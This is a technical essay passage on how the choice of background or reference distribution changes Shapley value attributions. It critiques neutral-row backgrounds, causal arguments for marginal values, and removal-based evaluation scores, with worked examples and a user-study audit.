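*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, July 2026) replaces the constructed point with observed rows. It takes the model's average prediction as the neutral level and uses rows with predictions close to that average as the background. This method doesn't require an artificial person or assume that the output always rises or always falls with a feature.

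Hentschel's main example is the model

$$f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean input, (0, 0), has a prediction of 1. But the average of (x₁ − 1)² is 2, because the variance of x₁ contributes 1 and the squared distance between its mean and 1 contributes another 1. The average prediction is therefore 2. Using the mean input as the reference explains the distance from 1, not from the average prediction.

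The two features don't interact in this model, so each attribution is the feature's own term minus the average of that term over the references:

$$\phi_1 = (x_1-1)^2 - \mathbb{E}_r\big[(r_1-1)^2\big], \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - \mathbb{E}_r[r_2].$$

Hentschel computed attributions for many inputs with several backgrounds and reported the average attributions. The last two columns below show the formulas' results for a single input, (−1, 1), whose prediction is 5. For Hentschel's backgrounds, these columns use reference averages inferred from the reported results.

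| Reference | Average prediction | Mean attribution, x₁ | Mean attribution, x₂ | Input (−1, 1): x₁ | Input (−1, 1): x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Constructed neutral point | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 | 3.62 | −0.62 |
| Random sample of 100 rows | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 1.78 | 1.04 |
| 101 neutral rows | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 | 2.56 | 0.44 |
| Whole population, exact | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

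Hentschel's mean attributions for x₁ are all about 0.07 higher than the formula predicts, which is too large a difference to be chance with the million inputs the paper reports. The shift is the same for every background, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The constructed point has the right prediction but gives x₂ a negative attribution for the input (−1, 1), although that input's x₂ is above average. The reported figures match the point (1.62, 1.62), where both features are at about the 95th percentile. Hentschel objects that few real observations are near it. The point is also not unique, since (−0.62, −0.62) puts both features at the same percentile and has the same prediction, 2. With that reference, the attributions for (−1, 1) are 1.38 and 1.62, so x₂ becomes the more important feature. Izzo and colleagues' guarantee of a single neutral point doesn't cover this model, whose output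 falls and then rises as x₁ increases.

The neutral rows avoid the arbitrary choice of a point, but they don't give the same attributions as the whole population, even though both have an average prediction of 2. The average prediction determines only v(∅), the value of the empty coalition. The value with every feature present is 5 whatever the background. The coalitions in between mix the explained input with the references, so they depend on which values the references have:

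| Reference | v(∅) | v({x₁}) | v({x₂}) | v({x₁, x₂}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 101 neutral rows | 2 | 4.56 | 2.44 | 5 |

Rows with predictions near 2 tend to have a high x₂, because a typical x₁ is close to 0 and contributes 1 to the prediction, so x₂ has to contribute about 1 as well. The average x₂ is 0.56 among the neutral rows and 0 in the population. This difference raises v({x₁}) by 0.56 and moves the same amount of attribution from x₂ to x₁, while the total stays at 3.

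Hentschel acknowledges that backgrounds with the same average prediction can give different attributions, and argues that the neutral rows are the right ones because the model gives each of them a neutral prediction, while the whole population includes rows with predictions far above and below 2. But the question "why 5 rather than the average of 2?" could call for a comparison with everyone or only with people whose own predictions are average. Preferring the second group requires an additional premise, which someone who wants to know how an applicant differs from applicants in general would reject.

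The neutral level also depends on the scale of the model's output. If two applicants have default probabilities of 0.02 and 0.26, their average is 0.14. Averaging their log-odds instead gives a probability of about 0.08, so a different set of rows counts as neutral. The proposal is also canonical for only one question. Hentschel accepts that other questions need other levels, such as the decision threshold when someone asks why the model accepted or rejected an applicant.

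Sometimes no rows are neutral. The model that hires men who lift well has an average output of 0.5, but its output for each applicant is 0 or 1. Every applicant is equally far from neutral, so a band around 0.5 contains either no applicants or all of them. If it contains all of them, the background is the ordinary marginal distribution.

### Neutral rows for handwritten digits

Hentschel also tested the method on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. A neural network that gives each image ten scores, one per digit, was trained on 70% of them and classified 98% of the rest correctly. Hentschel subtracted the mean of each image's ten scores from each score and defined the neutral level as the average of the resulting lists. He then chose 100 neutral images with scores near this level and adjusted the group slightly to bring its mean closer to that level.

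The distance from the neutral level was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random training images, 0.28 for 100 simulated images selected for neutrality, and 0.16 for the 100 neutral images. The neutral images were about 40% closer than the random ones, but the method selects images to make this distance small. If the neutral level is the average over the training set, using the entire training set would reduce the distance to zero. The result shows that the method can produce a small background with nearly the right average, but not that neutral images are a better reference than the full data.

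Selecting the rows by a fixed rule also removes the variation between runs. The attributions from different random samples of 100 images differed by about 10% of their typical size and shared 92% of the ten most important pixels, while the neutral images gave the same attributions every time, as any other fixed set of rows would. Hentschel notes that new training data or a retrained model would still change the result, and a retrained model would also change which rows are neutral. An auditor who compared the old and new explanations would then see the combined effects of the changed model and the changed reference.

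### The causal argument

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that causal reasoning settles the choice between marginal and conditional values in favor of marginal ones. They treat a model as a device whose inputs cause its output. To find an input's effect, one sets it to a value, which doesn't change the other inputs, and observes the output.

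Observing a value is different from setting it. In the hiring example, knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man, but typing "good lifter" into the model's input doesn't change the entry for sex. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Setting the inputs in S to the explained values leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, so

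$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where Y is the model's output, *do* marks values that someone has set rather than observed, and X_S̄ stands for the remaining inputs. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

The derivation is valid, and it explains why marginal values assign zero to a feature that the model ignores. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues are weaker support because they were circular. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with a supposedly correct answer for linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements, and the marginal values were closer. But that answer was the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

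Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Shapley Values* that changing one feature may change another in the real world. An applicant who gains five years of work experience also becomes five years older. Their method counts both a feature's direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effect through other features, and can separate the two. Janzing and colleagues avoid the objection by limiting their claim to the model's inputs and taking no position on real-world causes. This is reasonable for a developer who is checking what the model uses, but an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she changed something about her life also needs an explanation that includes real-world causes.

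Even for the developer, the causal argument doesn't determine which population the references should come from. It requires only that their weights stay the same from one coalition to the next. Janzing and colleagues define the starting level as the average prediction "over some distribution", and the derivation works for any distribution. In the hiring example, setting "male" is an intervention whether the developer draws lifting ability from all applicants, rejected applicants or rejected women, but each population gives different attributions.

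### Choosing the reference by its score

If theory can't identify the correct reference, one could try several and keep whichever gives the best explanations. A common test removes the features with the largest attributions and measures how far the prediction falls. If the explanation is good, those features should be the ones that matter most, so the fall should be large.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) uses tests of this kind to support a criterion for text models. Shapley methods often replace a missing word with one from another text, and the replacement may itself push the model towards an answer. For example, Lu replaced "plot" with other words in a film review that a model classed as negative. The predicted probability of "negative" was 0.71 for "plot is fun but vague" and 0.82 when "script" replaced "plot". "Plot" therefore appeared to count against the negative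 rating, although Lu considers that it supports that rating.

Lu's criterion is that a replacement x′ᵢ should leave the probability of each label y unchanged:

$$p(y \mid x'_i) = p(y).$$

Lu instead favours replacements that leave the model as uncertain as possible between the labels, to avoid estimating p(y). This differs from matching p(y) when the labels aren't equally common. In the Give Me Some Credit data, an uninformative value should leave the predicted probability of falling seriously behind at the overall rate of 6.7%, whereas a model is most uncertain at 50%.

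The method takes the model's output with the replacement in place and multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the replacement leaves the model more uncertain. Lu doesn't discuss a drawback of this weighting, which is that the value of a coalition depends on which word is about to join it. As a result, there is no single value function, and the attributions need not add up to the difference between two predictions. A word that the model ignores can also get a positive attribution, because the weight lowers one of two equal outputs before the subtraction.

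Lu tested the method on five text datasets. For three of them, this table gives the average fall in the predicted probability when padding, a neutral filler symbol, replaces the 20% of words with the highest attributions:

| Dataset | Marginal | Marginal, reweighted | Conditional | Conditional, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| SNIPS (spoken commands) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
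| 20Newsgroup (topics) | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Reweighting improved the score in every case, and Lu got similar results by deleting the words instead of padding them. But neither of the two original references was consistently better, since the marginal one did better on film reviews and the conditional one on newsgroup topics.

The larger problem is that the test needs its own way of removing features, and the padding it uses is also a reference point. Anyone who accepts padding as the right way to represent a missing word in the test could use it to compute the Shapley values directly, but Lu's comparison doesn't include that option.

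Some tests score an explanation by removing features in the order it ranks them and measuring how fast the model's output falls. For a linear model, such a test gives the best possible score to Shapley values computed with the same reference that the test uses to replace features. If the test replaces each removed feature with its value in some input r, removing feature i lowers the output by β_i(x_i − r_i), where β_i is the feature's coefficient and x_i is its original value. This is exactly the feature's Shapley value with r as the reference, so removing the features with the largest Shapley values first lowers the output fastest. The zero reference therefore gets the best possible score when the test replaces features with zeros, and the mean reference does when the test uses means.

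Picard and colleagues prove a related result for other attribution methods. For example, if a model adds the first feature to three times the second and the input is (5, 1), setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 5, while setting the second to zero lowers it by 3. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature separately changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second feature matters more in this test. Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a large image classifier and found that the methods' ranking changed substantially with how the test removed pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues similarly found that a blurred reference did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

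Starting from a blank image and adding the most important pixels gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring because most of the score comes from images unlike anything in the training data. The score therefore mainly favors methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Izzo and colleagues avoided unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model without the removed features. But if two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, the retrained model can switch to the other. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so an explanation that named the right feature wrongly gets a lower score.

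A reference could be tested directly if the correct attributions were known. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learns reference values by minimising a loss, and reports that they gave more accurate Shapley values than other references on images of digits. The correct values came from a decision tree built from "and" and "or" rules. But such a tree can supply correct Shapley values only if it also specifies the output when a part is absent, which is the point in dispute.

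### Do the scores track usefulness to people?

High scores might still be useful if they came with explanations that help people. Lu compared the attributions with one researcher's rankings of the words. Reweighting the marginal values raised the average rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.23 for film reviews, but only from 0.129 to 0.132 for spoken commands. For the conditional values on spoken commands, the correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.10, even though the removal score improved.

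The April 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is a much larger test, with 3,735 case reviews. It compared eight kinds of Shapley value, including two based on the model's output. One of these used artificial inputs that get a different decision, and the other used only rows with predictions in a chosen range. Each participant saw different kinds of explanation in random order, without knowing which was which, and some cases had no explanation. The layout stayed the same throughout, and the analysis adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

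The table shows results for four of the references. The removal score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score measures how quickly it regains confidence as they are restored, so higher is better. The last three columns give odds ratios, relative to the average explanation for clarity and to no explanation for confidence and accuracy.

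| Reference | Removal score | Insertion score | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Rows with chosen predictions | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Product of marginals | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

The zero reference had the best removal score of all eight but the lowest clarity. Rows chosen by their predictions had the best insertion score, but participants often found those explanations confusing too. The product of marginals was the clearest but had unremarkable scores. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

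No kind of explanation reliably made decisions more accurate, but conditional values, artificial inputs and the mean reference all made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead people to trust a model too much.

The audit has limits as a test of references. It covers only tabular data, and few of the participants were professional fraud analysts. The differences in removal scores are small compared with their variation across datasets and models. The audit also came out before Hentschel's proposal, so the low clarity it found for rows with chosen predictions may not apply to rows with average predictions.

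The explanations participants saw were also approximations. To produce them quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values, then checked the predictions against a slower calculation. The two methods agreed on the most important feature in 90% of cases for the zero reference, but in only 63% for conditional values and 53% for artificial inputs. The last two increased confidence the most, even though they often put the wrong feature first.
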